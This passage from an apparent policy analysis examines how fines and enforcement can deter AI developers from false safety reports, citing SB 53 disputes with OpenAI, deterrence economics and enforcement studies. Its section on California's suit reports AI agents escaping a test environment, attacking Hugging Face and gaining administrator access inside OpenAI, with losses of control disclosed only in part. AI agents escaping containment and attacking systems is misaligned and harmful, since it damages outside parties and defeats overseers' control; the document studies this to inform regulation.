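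The university researchers could use their own equipment to test the same kind of car Volkswagen sold to the public, and compare the results with a published limit. Before release, an AI model exists only on computers the developer controls. By the time outsiders can use it, the developer has often trained it further and added safeguards. If the released model refuses to answer a question about weapons, an outside tester can't easily tell whether it is capable of answering, whereas the developer may have tested a version that didn't refuse.

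The test questions may also be secret, often for good reason, since publishing them could help someone build a weapon or let later models learn the answers. An outside tester who gets a different score can't show that the developer's score was false, because both the model and the test may have differed. If a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that define it), outsiders can examine the final version thoroughly, but they still don't have the version the developer tested.

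### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

Outsiders can more easily check whether a developer has done what it publicly promised. For example, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI breached SB 53 at least three times in 2026 by leaving risk tiers out of its system cards. Forlini found the tiers missing for three releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The watchdog needed only public documents, so finding the alleged breaches took little effort.

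The second link is less certain than it looks, because the gap is a discrepancy only if OpenAI had promised to publish the tiers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to estimating risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It describes the company's approach to harmful manipulation, and most of its tiers for loss of control, as exploratory. The company keeps the full results in a separate model report and promises to publish details in system cards "or in other reporting". OpenAI could argue that a system card without tiers is consistent with these terms. But the company also writes that it reviews the tiers in every category before it accepts a model's remaining risk, and readers could reasonably expect to see some result of that review.

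OpenAI maintains that it complied. It described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its safety work, and the newer document as an explanation of how that work meets legal requirements. The Midas Project answers that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

The two sides had a similar argument in February over a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and that the Midas Project alleged the company had released it without the safeguards against misalignment that this rating required. OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It admitted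 that it had no definitive test of that ability and relied on indirect ones. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

Ambiguous wording makes the third link, intent, much harder to prove, and a developer that writes its own safety rules can word them loosely. If a rule has two plausible readings, the developer can claim it honestly chose the more convenient one, and California's law protects reasonable statements made in good faith.

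We don't know whether either allegation has reached the fourth link. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law, but would neither confirm nor deny any investigation. No SB 53 case over the missing safeguards or the missing tiers appears to have become public by early December. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still groups capability tests under the older framework's categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The last overlaps with loss of control, which in the newer framework includes the risk of models improving themselves.

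### California's suit against OpenAI

In a separate matter, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hundreds of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, were running on experimental OpenAI models. They got out of their test environment onto the internet and attacked the platform for about two and a half days.

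The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public by assuring them that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. It alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The case concerns how OpenAI described its testing rather than any particular score, but readers of a safety report rely on both kinds of statement.

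OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later. The attack was discovered because the agents had broken into another company's computers and that company noticed. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, an attack that would have had no outside victim to report it.

Investigators with legal powers then found a possible discrepancy. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to them that it had lost control of its agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The company may have disclosed selectively, or the difference may have an innocent explanation, such as counts that used different definitions or covered different periods.

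The state served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on September 30. Bonta alleges that the company responded to the state's subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If this is accurate, the investigators depended largely on what OpenAI chose to hand over, even with subpoena power. Now that the state has sued, it can ask a judge to order the company to produce more.

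The way OpenAI learned of the attack helps both sides on the question of intent. If the company didn't know its agents had escaped, it can't have been hiding the attack while it was happening. But its ignorance suggests that its monitoring was worse than it had claimed. To show misreporting, California would have to prove that people at OpenAI knew this when they vouched for the monitoring. Bonta alleges that the company ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before the attack, but missing them would not show that it lied.

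The state may not need to prove intent to win. It sued under public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law. California courts have held that a business practice can be fraudulent under the Unfair Competition Law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the business didn't intend to deceive. That makes the third link easier to pass, although a win on this basis wouldn't show that OpenAI knowingly misled anyone.

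OpenAI rejects Bonta's description of its conduct. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In a statement, the company said it had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It said it had also engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Publishing an outside report counts against the idea of a cover-up, but Hugging Face already knew about the attack, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret for long.

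The suit shows that an authority will act, in this case about four months after the attack. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported on November 23 that Bonta had repeated the accusations in a newsletter the day before. The court has not yet ruled on them, so it is not known whether the suit will lead to a penalty. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and orders to change the company's practices.

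### What the developer believes

A lawsuit can deter other developers long before a court rules on it, because deterrence depends on how likely executives think they are to be caught and punished. They have little evidence to judge this by, since SB 53 took effect only in January 2026 and there is almost no record of how often the state investigates or wins.

Small misjudgements about each link compound into a large error in p. If the invented developer's executives put every link in the table ten percentage points too low, they will believe that p is 1.8%, and if they put every link ten points too high, they will believe it is 11.8%. The expected cost of the same $6 billion sanction is then $108 million in the first case and $706 million in the second, so they will expect to profit from a $300 million lie only in the first. Because executives act on the p they believe, an authority that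 quietly improves its checks will catch more false reports but won't deter more of them until developers hear about the change.

The executives know better than any regulator which tests left detailed logs, how many people saw the results and whether any of those people are unhappy, so they can choose to falsify the reports least likely to be caught. Suppose that half of the invented developer's tests involve several teams, and a false report on one of them has an 8% chance of sanction. A small, loyal team runs the other half and keeps few records, which lowers the chance to 2%. A regulator who knew only the 5% average would set the sanction at $6 billion. A false report on one of the widely seen tests would then have an expected cost of $480 million, and the developer would report those tests honestly. For the other tests the expected cost would be only $120 million, less than the gain from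 lying, so the developer would lie. Deterring those lies would take a sanction of $15 billion.

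## Whether larger fines can make up for rare detection

If authorities rarely catch false reports, a legislature can pay for more investigators or raise the fine. Raising the fine looks much cheaper, since writing a larger figure into a statute costs almost nothing. At a 5% chance of sanction, the hypothetical developer must face a loss of $6 billion to be deterred. But legislators have set far smaller fines for false safety statements, and even a very large fine can deter less than this calculation implies.

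### The multiplier

Economists usually derive the multiplier from the harm that an offence does. Polinsky and Shavell consider a person who gains g from an act that does harm h, and who pays a fine f with probability p. The person commits the act if g > pf, whereas society is better off only if g > h. The two conditions coincide when the expected fine equals the harm, pf = h, which gives

f = h/p

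Bentham proposed this rule in 1789, and Becker emphasised it. If society wants to stop false reports altogether, g replaces h and the rule becomes f = g/p. The multiplier is 1/p in both versions, or 20 when p is 5% and 100 when p is 1%. At p = 5%, if the invented developer published twenty false reports, it would gain $300 million from each, or $6 billion in all, and could expect to be fined for only one. That fine has to cancel the gain from all twenty.

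Since lost reputation, R, also counts towards the sanction, the fine itself has to supply only g/p − R.

### Why the highest fine is the cheapest

The multiplier treats p as fixed, but a state also chooses p when it decides how much to spend on investigators. Suppose spending $20 million a year on inspecting developers produces a 5% chance of sanction, and $100 million produces a 20% chance. A $6 billion fine with the smaller budget and a $1.5 billion fine with the larger one both have an expected cost of $300 million. They deter equally well, but the $6 billion fine saves the state $80 million a year. A $30 billion fine with a 1% chance of sanction would save even more.

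A fine only moves money from one owner to another, while an investigation uses up people's time. Polinsky and Shavell therefore prove that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the best fine is everything the offender owns. If the fine were any smaller, the state could raise it, cut the enforcement budget until the expected fine pf returned to its original level, and keep the savings. Stigler remarks in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published in 1970) that seizing all of an offender's property may not cost much more than collecting a moderate fine.

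The state should let the expected fine fall slightly below the harm. Closing that gap would require more investigators, and the few extra people deterred would have gained almost as much as they harmed others, so stopping them is hardly worth the cost. This argument is weaker for false safety reports if they do far more harm than the developer gains.

The result changes if offenders dislike risk. A small chance of losing everything is a heavy burden on those who still offend, so a lower fine with more frequent detection is usually better. But under a fault-based rule, people who comply never pay, so they bear no risk and the highest fine is again the best. The American laws on false safety statements are fault-based, because they exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. In theory, that exemption is a reason to set fines higher, as long as courts don't mistake honest reports for false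 ones. But according to the California State Assembly analysis, the amendments that added the exemption to California's law also cut the maximum fine from $10 million.

### When the developer cannot pay

A company can't lose more than it has. If W is the most that an authority could collect, raising the fine above W has no effect, and deterrence requires

p ≥ g/W

The hypothetical developer could probably pay a $6 billion fine, about 13 months' operating profit, by borrowing or selling shares. If the chance of sanction were 1%, the fine would have to be $30 billion, or five and a half years' profit, and the developer would have to raise the money from investors who had just learned that it lied. A start-up could pay much less. If it has $1 billion and would gain $100 million from a false report, no fine can deter it unless the chance of sanction is at least 10%.

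A fine on one company in a group may also leave the rest of the group's assets untouched. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), a consumer-protection suit over how OpenAI marketed ChatGPT, names five OpenAI companies as defendants. According to the state, one of them manages the subscriptions and another owns the core intellectual property. Suing all five makes more of the group's assets available to pay a penalty.

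### What the law allows

For a developer the size of the invented one, the law caps fines far below the amount that would cause bankruptcy. Three American states have passed laws with nearly identical wording: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's RAISE Act, whose rules on statements are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315. Each forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. The New York penalties are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), and the European ones are in the European Commission's *Article 101*. A misleading safety claim can also breach consumer-protection law, and a listed developer such as Anthropic must not deceive investors.

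| Law | Highest fine | State of mind | Who can bring a case | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | $1 million per violation | Exempts reasonable statements made in good faith | Attorney general | Since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same exemption | Attorney general | From January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Same as New York | Same exemption | Attorney general | From January 1, 2027 |
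| AI Act, European Union | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Intent or negligence | European Commission | Since August 2, 2026 |
| Unfair Competition Law, California | $2,500 per violation | No intent needed | Attorney general and local prosecutors | Yes |
| Securities Exchange Act, United States | A fixed sum or the offender's gain, whichever is larger, plus repayment of the gain | Intent or recklessness, under the main antifraud rule | Securities regulator; investors can sue for their losses | Yes |

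The state laws ban every frontier developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but their fines apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up that trained a frontier model on investors' money could break the ban without owing the fine.

None of the three state laws lets members of the public sue for the fine. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and New York expressly rule out private suits, while California has no such clause and separately lets employees sue over retaliation. Private suits would probably add little to enforcement by the attorney general here. Polinsky and Shavell explain that such suits work best when victims know who harmed them, as with a broken contract. People at risk from an AI model may never learn that the developer's report about it was false.

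The state laws also don't define how to count violations. If a developer repeats one false score in a system card, a risk report and a summary for the state, that may be one violation or three. In New York or Illinois, fines for three violations could reach $7 million if the second and third count as subsequent violations. Under the Unfair Competition Law, California courts have sometimes counted each deceptive message as a separate violation. A million messages at $2,500 each would total $2.5 billion, so the way violations are counted can affect the total fine far more than the amount the statute sets for each one.

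Article 101 of the EU AI Act covers breaches of the Act and misleading answers to the Commission's formal requests for information. It probably covers a lie in a published system card only if the lie also breaches one of the developer's duties under the Act, such as testing and documenting the model.

The Council of the EU adopted a reform called the AI Omnibus on June 29, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*), but it did not change these fines. The reform postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*), while the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% began on August 2 as planned (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The reform also gave the EU's AI Office powers to inspect premises and impose periodic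 penalty payments (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*). Periodic payments can push a developer to hand over documents it is openly withholding, but they do little against a false report that nobody has noticed.

### The worked example under each law

The next table applies these fines to the invented developer, with its $50 billion revenue and $300 million gain. It leaves out any loss of reputation.

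| Fine | Amount | Chance of sanction needed to deter | Largest gain deterred at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Too small even at 100% | $50,000 |
| New York or Illinois, a later violation | $3 million | Too small even at 100% | $150,000 |
| AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | 20% | $75 million |
| Unfair Competition Law, one million violations | $2.5 billion | 12% | $125 million |
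| Securities Exchange Act, a fine equal to the gain plus repayment | $600 million | 50% | None |

Even if California caught every false report, it would have to prove 300 separate violations to take away the developer's gain. At a 5% chance of sanction, it would have to prove 6,000. For a company this size, the state fine matters mainly as an official finding that the company misled the public, which may damage its reputation.

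The European fine comes much closer. It is a percentage of revenue, so it grows with the company, as does the gain from avoiding a delay. Under the earlier assumptions, in which a six-week delay costs the developer 12% of its sales at a 44% margin, that gain is about 0.6% of annual revenue for a company of any size. A 3% fine is five times the gain, so it deters lying only if p is at least 20%. If p is 5%, the fine deters only lies that avoid a delay of about a week and a half or less.

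The securities fine rises with the developer's gain but is not multiplied to offset a low chance of detection. An offender who repays the gain and pays the same amount again loses twice what it gained, so it can still expect to profit if the chance of sanction is below 50%, however large the gain. Investors' claims could add much more, because no statute fixes their total. At a 5% chance, investors would have to recover $5.4 billion for the total sanction to reach $6 billion. For a company worth $965 billion, that could happen if a tenth of the shares changed hands while the lie was inflating the price and the price of those shares then fell by 5.6%. The investors would have to show that the report was important to them, that the company knew it was false or was reckless about it, and that the exposure caused the fall.

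Legislators have considered higher fines and then dropped them. An earlier version of New York's law allowed fines of up to $10 million for a violation, according to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* compares SB 53 with a vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, which set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. If the invented developer spent $1 billion on computing for a model, a 30% penalty would be $300 million, which would deter it only if it was certain to have to pay.

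Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, that OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53. The changes Constantin describes would extend the law to models still in training and strengthen cybersecurity protections. The law would then cover more conduct, but a developer that lied about that conduct would still have little to fear from a $1 million fine.

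### Small lies and large ones

If a legislature did allow fines in the billions but applied the same fine to every false report, the fine would give offenders no reason to choose a minor false report over a serious one. As Stigler explained, if a state executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, someone who has committed an assault has no further reason not to kill. If it cuts off a thief's hand for taking $5, the thief may as well take $5,000. Offenders have an incentive to stop at the smaller offence, called marginal deterrence, only if the larger one carries a heavier expected penalty.

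Suppose the invented developer can slightly misreport a score and gain $100 million, or hide a dangerous capability and gain $300 million. Either lie has a 5% chance of being punished, and the law caps the fine at $5 billion. If both lies carry the full fine, each has an expected cost of $250 million. The developer would lose $150 million on average by misreporting the score but gain $50 million by hiding the capability, so it hides the capability.

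If the authority cuts the fine for the small lie to $500 million, the expected fine falls to $25 million and the developer nets $75 million from that lie. The developer now prefers it to the large lie. The authority gets a less dangerous report by setting a fine too low to deter the small lie. In general, for the developer to prefer the small lie, the gap between the two fines has to be at least the difference between the two gains, divided by p. Here, that is $4 billion.

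This problem arises only when the maximum fine is too small to deter the large lie. A $6 billion fine would have deterred both lies. Bigger lies may also be easier to catch. Stigler notes that the state pursues large offences more tenaciously, and hiding a whole capability probably involves more tests and witnesses than slightly misstating a score. If the large lie had an 8% chance of being sanctioned, the $5 billion fine would be enough to deter it.

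Current laws provide little marginal deterrence. SB 53 bases the fine on the severity of the violation, but the maximum is $1 million both for a false statement and for a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. Suppose a developer has skipped a test that its framework requires. If it admits this, it may have to pay $1 million. If it falsely reports that it ran the test, it risks $2 million for two violations, but with a 5% chance of sanction, the expected fine is only $100,000. In Europe, the 3% limit also covers both a breach of the Act and a misleading answer about the breach. A developer that already expects the maximum fine for the breach may see little further risk in lying about it, unless the Commission would fine it separately for each.

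### Reluctant courts and concealment

The case for the highest possible fine assumes that p depends only on how much the state spends on enforcement. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that p may also depend on the fine. They cite the economist James Andreoni, who argued in 1991 that high sanctions may make juries less willing to convict, and Arun Malik, who argued in 1990 that such sanctions may lead offenders to work harder to avoid detection.

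Even if courts become more reluctant, a larger fine deters more as long as p multiplied by the fine goes up. Doubling the fine deters more only if p falls by less than half. In the chain of probabilities behind the 5%, a penalty had a 70% chance of surviving negotiation and appeal. Suppose that doubling the fine to $12 billion cut that chance to 35%, because judges thought it far too large for a few points on a test. The expected cost would stay at about $300 million, so the larger fine would deter no more than the original. If the chance fell below 35%, the larger fine would deter less.

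Reluctance is most likely when the visible offence looks minor and the evidence of intent is weak. It should matter less when investigators find an email ordering staff to delete a result. The US Constitution forbids excessive fines, which gives a developer another ground for appeal. A multiplied fine is especially easy to attack as excessive, since most of it makes up for offences that nobody caught.

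The value of concealment grows in proportion to the fine. Suppose the invented developer could halve its chance of sanction, from 5% to 2.5%, by running its alarming tests with a small team, outside the usual logs. Under a $1 million fine, this would save it $25,000 on average, which would hardly justify the effort. Under a $6 billion fine, it would save $150 million. If the precautions cost $50 million, the developer would pay for them, and its total expected cost would be $200 million: $50 million for the precautions plus $150 million in expected fines. That is less than its $300 million gain from lying, so the fine that seemed just large enough no longer deters. The fine would have to rise to $10 billion to do so, and the developer would still waste $50 million on hiding evidence whenever it did lie.

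A developer can also reduce its legal risk by not looking for problems. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn that a company has a reason to skip a risk assessment, or do it less rigorously, if it must report only when it carries one out and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment. Higher fines for false reports would strengthen that reason, because a developer that never ran a test can't misstate its result. SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it. But the developer writes the framework, and the fine for ignoring it is at most $1 million. A much larger fine for lying would therefore need to be paired with a comparable penalty for failing to test.

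### Shareholders pay, often years later

Even a fine that the company can afford may hardly affect the people who decided to lie. Suppose an executive will receive a $20 million bonus if a model ships on time, and owns $200 million of shares in a company worth $965 billion. A $6 billion fine reduces the value of those shares by about $1.2 million. If the chance of being fined is 5%, the executive's expected loss is about $62,000, or 0.3% of the bonus. The other shareholders bear almost all of the fine, and most of them knew nothing about the report.

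A company fine deters such an executive only if the board passes some of the penalty on, for example by reclaiming the bonus or dismissing the executive after exposure. A larger possible fine gives the board more reason to set such rules in advance. This works least well when the directors share in the same bonuses, or when the decision was made too far down the company for them to hear of it. Damages for investors have a further weakness, because the company's current shareholders compensate people who bought at the inflated price, and many investors belong to both groups.

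Delay weakens the fine as well, as the Volkswagen case showed. With a delay of t years and a yearly discount rate of r, the smallest fine that deters is

f = g(1 + r)^t / p

A legislature could largely correct for the delay in fining a company by charging interest from the date of the false report. But the interest would not affect an executive who had already collected the bonus, sold the shares and left.

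### Penalties for individuals

Fining executives directly would avoid making shareholders pay, but individuals run out of money sooner than companies do. If an executive with $200 million in shares could lie to get a $20 million bonus and had a 5% chance of being sanctioned, the fine would have to be $400 million to deter the lie. A fine that took all $200 million would have an expected cost of only $10 million.

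When a fine has reached this limit, the state can add a prison term. Polinsky and Shavell show that it should do so only after raising the fine as high as possible, because imprisonment takes public money and harms the prisoner, while a fine only transfers money. But they conclude that under a fault-based rule, the threat of prison is always worth adding if fines alone are too weak, because nobody is imprisoned when everyone complies. For the executive in the example, the prison term would have to seem as bad as losing another $200 million.

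The three state AI laws fine companies, and none of them provides for imprisoning executives over a false safety statement. Wilful violations of the Securities Exchange Act can already bring up to 20 years in prison, but prosecutors would have to show that a false test report had also deceived investors.

In a consumer-protection suit, the Florida Attorney General is asking the court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. The state alleges that Altman directed the company's safety policies and approved deceptive conduct. The case mostly concerns how OpenAI advertised ChatGPT, rather than its reports of dangerous capabilities. If the state won, executives might check public safety claims more carefully, because they could no longer assume that only the company would pay.

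Personal liability has weaknesses too. A company may promise to reimburse its executives or buy insurance for them, which turns a personal fine back into a cost for shareholders. Prison avoids this problem, but it is likely to be the penalty courts are most hesitant to impose. Executives also have a reason to stay ignorant of how their staff ran a test. Since 2002, US law has addressed a similar problem by requiring chief executives to certify company accounts. A comparable rule for test reports would make one named person responsible for asking how the testers got their results. The Illinois General Assembly has required a lead auditor to sign the annual audit of a large developer's compliance, but hasn't required an executive to sign the developer's test reports. The audits begin in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

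### Bans on release and loss of a licence

A ban on selling a model isn't subject to the statutes' dollar limits on fines, and a larger company automatically loses more from it. Regulators may also be able to impose a ban before a long court case ends, as they did when they refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels. The European Commission has a similar power under Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets it require companies to restrict or withdraw a model.

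However, bans have to be long to deter. If the invented developer lied to avoid a six-week delay, a six-week ban on the model would roughly cancel out what it gained. At a 5% chance of sanction, the ban would have to last twenty times as long, or 120 weeks. OpenAI recently replaced its flagship after 75 days, so the banned model would be obsolete long before the ban ended. The ban would therefore have to cover every new model the developer made. It might then need fewer than 120 weeks, since the developer would lose more customers each month as its older models fell behind.

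Suspending all of the developer's sales would work faster. The developer would lose about $420 million a week at a 44% margin, and $6 billion in just over 14 weeks. But in that time its customers would lose services they would have paid $13.6 billion for. Some could switch to a competitor, but a hospital or government department that had built its systems on the developer's models would find that hard. An authority would probably hesitate to order such a suspension, and the developer would know it. The threat of a ban on new releases is more believable because existing customers would keep the services they already use.

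From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will have a rule that resembles a licence, because a large frontier developer will need an up-to-date disclosure statement on file before it can build, release or run a frontier model there. But the New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. The penalty for failing to file, or for leaving false information uncorrected, is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, and Illinois has the same daily amount. Neither state makes the right to operate depend on honest test reports. If a legislature added that condition, a developer caught lying could lose access to a whole state's customers, and the $1 million limit would matter much less.

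## What studies show about certainty and severity of punishment

Under Becker's rule, the chance of a sanction (p) and its size (S) are interchangeable. Researchers can test this, because if offenders are indifferent to risk, a 1% rise in p should reduce offences by as much as a 1% rise in S. Most research on crime has found that p matters more. But little of that research concerns companies, and hardly any concerns reports that outsiders can't check.

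### Street crime

Eide, Rubin and Shepherd (2006), in *Economics of Crime*, surveyed statistical studies that used data on states, police districts and individuals. Most found that a higher probability of punishment deters crime, and that greater severity does too, but less. The survey leaves out corporate crime. Comparisons between places also have a basic weakness, because crime also affects enforcement. A city with many burglaries may hire more police, and its crowded courts may give shorter sentences.

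Later researchers looked for changes in enforcement that local crime had not caused. After terrorists bombed a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in 1994, the government posted police at Jewish institutions across the city. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky, in *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (2004), compared car thefts on the guarded blocks with thefts elsewhere in the same neighbourhoods. Thefts fell by about three-quarters on the guarded blocks and hardly changed even one or two blocks away. Some thieves may have moved to other streets, in which case the guards prevented fewer thefts than the comparison suggests.

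*The Deterrence Effect of Prison* (David Lee and Justin McCrary, 2017) uses Florida arrest records to test whether more severe punishment deters crime. When young offenders turn 18, adult courts take over their cases and the expected time in custody roughly triples. Offending fell by only about 2% at that birthday. The study's main weakness is its sample, since teenagers who already have arrest records may be unusually impulsive or badly informed about sentences.

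*Criminal Deterrence* (2017), a review by Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary, found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing, and far less that it responds to the severity of sentences. Daniel Nagin reached a similar view in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), but pointed out that the evidence mostly concerns the chance of being caught. Researchers know much less about whether a higher chance of conviction after arrest deters crime. This gap matters for test reports because a developer's p also depends on proof and enforcement.

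Becker knew in 1968 that people with experience of the courts thought the certainty of punishment mattered more than its severity, and he inferred that offenders must like risk. Impatience is another explanation. If an offender discounts the future at 10% a year, doubling a sentence from ten years to twenty makes the punishment only 39% worse, because the added years are so far away. A fine that is due at once isn't discounted, so doubling it doubles the punishment.

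*Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (2012) reports a laboratory experiment by Lana Friesen in which punishment came without delay. Participants knew the chance of punishment and the size of the fine when they decided whether to comply with a rule. Raising the fine deterred them more than an equivalent rise in the chance of punishment, as Becker's model predicts for people who dislike risk. The stakes were tiny compared with a developer's, and no executive knows the chance of punishment so exactly. Still, the experiment suggests that the weak effect of long prison sentences may not carry over to fines.

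### The Danish tax experiment

Tax reporting is more like test reporting than car theft is, because the taxpayer supplies the figures. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Henrik Kleven and four colleagues describe an experiment they ran with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. Danish employers, banks and pension funds report most income directly to the authority, so the researchers could separate this income from income that only the taxpayer reported.

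The auditors found that Danish taxpayers had hidden well under 1% of the income that third parties reported, but about 40% of the income that no third party reported. Total evasion was only around 2%, because third parties reported nearly all income. Most taxpayers hid nothing that the auditors could find.

Before the next round of returns, the authority sent letters to randomly chosen taxpayers. Some letters said an audit was certain, others said there was a 50% chance of one, and a comparison group received no letter. People who received a letter reported more income, and the letters saying an audit was certain had the larger effect. The people audited in the first round also reported more the following year. Almost all of the increase was in income that no one else reported to the authority.

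Taxpayers weren't randomly assigned to one kind of income or the other, so people who wanted to cheat may have sought out work that left no record. The letters avoid that problem because they were sent at random. The auditors couldn't find all the undeclared cash, so the true figure for self-reported income may be above 40%. The largest limitation is that the authority never varied the penalty. The experiment shows that people respond strongly to the chance of an audit, but it can't show whether they would have responded as strongly to a larger fine.

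A developer's unpublished test results are like income that only the taxpayer reports, since nobody outside the company sends the state a second copy. Under the same penalties, the same population of taxpayers was almost perfectly honest about income that others also reported and hid much of the income that only they reported. A developer's good record on statements that outsiders can check is therefore weak evidence that the rest of its reports are honest. The 40% figure for taxpayers does not, however, predict how often developers lie.

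### Fines and inspections for polluting factories

In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied how companies respond when a regulator fines another company. They used monthly water pollution records, mostly from the 1990s, from about 200 large American pulp and paper mills. After a state fined one mill, the violation rate in that state fell by about two-thirds over the following year. Almost all of the fall came from other mills. Sanctions without a fine, such as warning letters, had no detectable effect.

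A fine on one mill changes other managers' estimate of the chance that the regulator will act, but not the maximum penalty they face. If a first successful case against one AI developer raised its competitors' estimates of p from 3% to 5%, the smallest sanction that would deter each of them from a lie worth $300 million would fall from $10 billion to $6 billion.

The two-thirds figure comes from records, not an experiment. States may fine mills when violations are unusually frequent, in which case violations might have fallen even without the fine. The mills also measured and reported their own discharges, so some managers may have responded to a neighbour's fine by falsifying their readings instead of polluting less. Falsification is a crime, which makes this less likely, but the records can't rule it out.

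*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a randomized trial of inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state's environmental regulator roughly doubled inspections at about half of a sample of 960 factories, chosen at random. Those factories complied only slightly more often than the others.

The extra visits failed partly because inspectors made them at random. When the regulator chose which factories to visit, it concentrated on those it suspected of being dirtiest, visiting some around ten times a year and many others less than once. Random visits found fewer extreme polluters. The regulator also reserved severe penalties, such as closing a factory, mainly for extreme cases, so a manager whose factory moderately exceeded the limit could expect more visits but hardly any more punishment. If each visit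 has a 1% chance of ending in a penalty, going from two visits a year to four raises the yearly chance of a penalty only from about 2% to about 4%.

Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate depends on a mathematical model of how the regulator picks its targets, while the weak effect of the extra visits was measured directly in the trial. The setting is unusual because Indian law at the time gave the regulator few moderate penalties. A separate Gujarat trial changed how factories' auditors were chosen and paid and had much better results, so inspections can work when the inspectors have reason to report what they find.

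*What Works?* (2016), a systematic review by Natalie Schell-Busey and three colleagues, combined several dozen studies of corporate offending. New laws and punishments had no clear average effect on their own. Regulatory measures such as inspections did somewhat better in some comparisons, and combinations of several measures reduced offending most consistently, though it's impossible to tell which part of a combination worked. Few of the studies were experiments, and they covered offences as different as pollution and unsafe workplaces. The review gives little support to relying on a higher maximum fine alone, but it doesn't show how companies would respond to fines in the billions, since hardly any had faced one.

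### Clinical trial results and fines nobody has paid

American law on clinical trials is the nearest parallel to a reporting duty with a severe but unused penalty. A drug company tests its own product, and a bad result can reduce its sales. Since 2007, federal law has required the sponsors of many trials to post their results on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of collecting the main data. A rule that took effect in 2017 settled which trials the law covers. The maximum fine rises with inflation and is now $15,107 a day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors regarding unpublished clinical trial results*. At that rate, it would take 67 days for a sponsor to owe $1 million, the most that California can fine an AI developer for one violation.

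DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked every trial they could identify whose results were due under the new rule by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 63.8% of the 4,209 trials, and on time for 40.9%. The proportion reported on time had stopped rising in July 2018. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion in fines. They found no record that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had collected any fines or taken any other action under the rule.

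Their study covers almost the whole population of trials, which avoids the usual sampling problems. However, they had no comparison group of similar trials under a regulator that did impose fines, so they can't show how much the lack of fines contributed. They also checked only whether results were on the registry, not whether those results were accurate.

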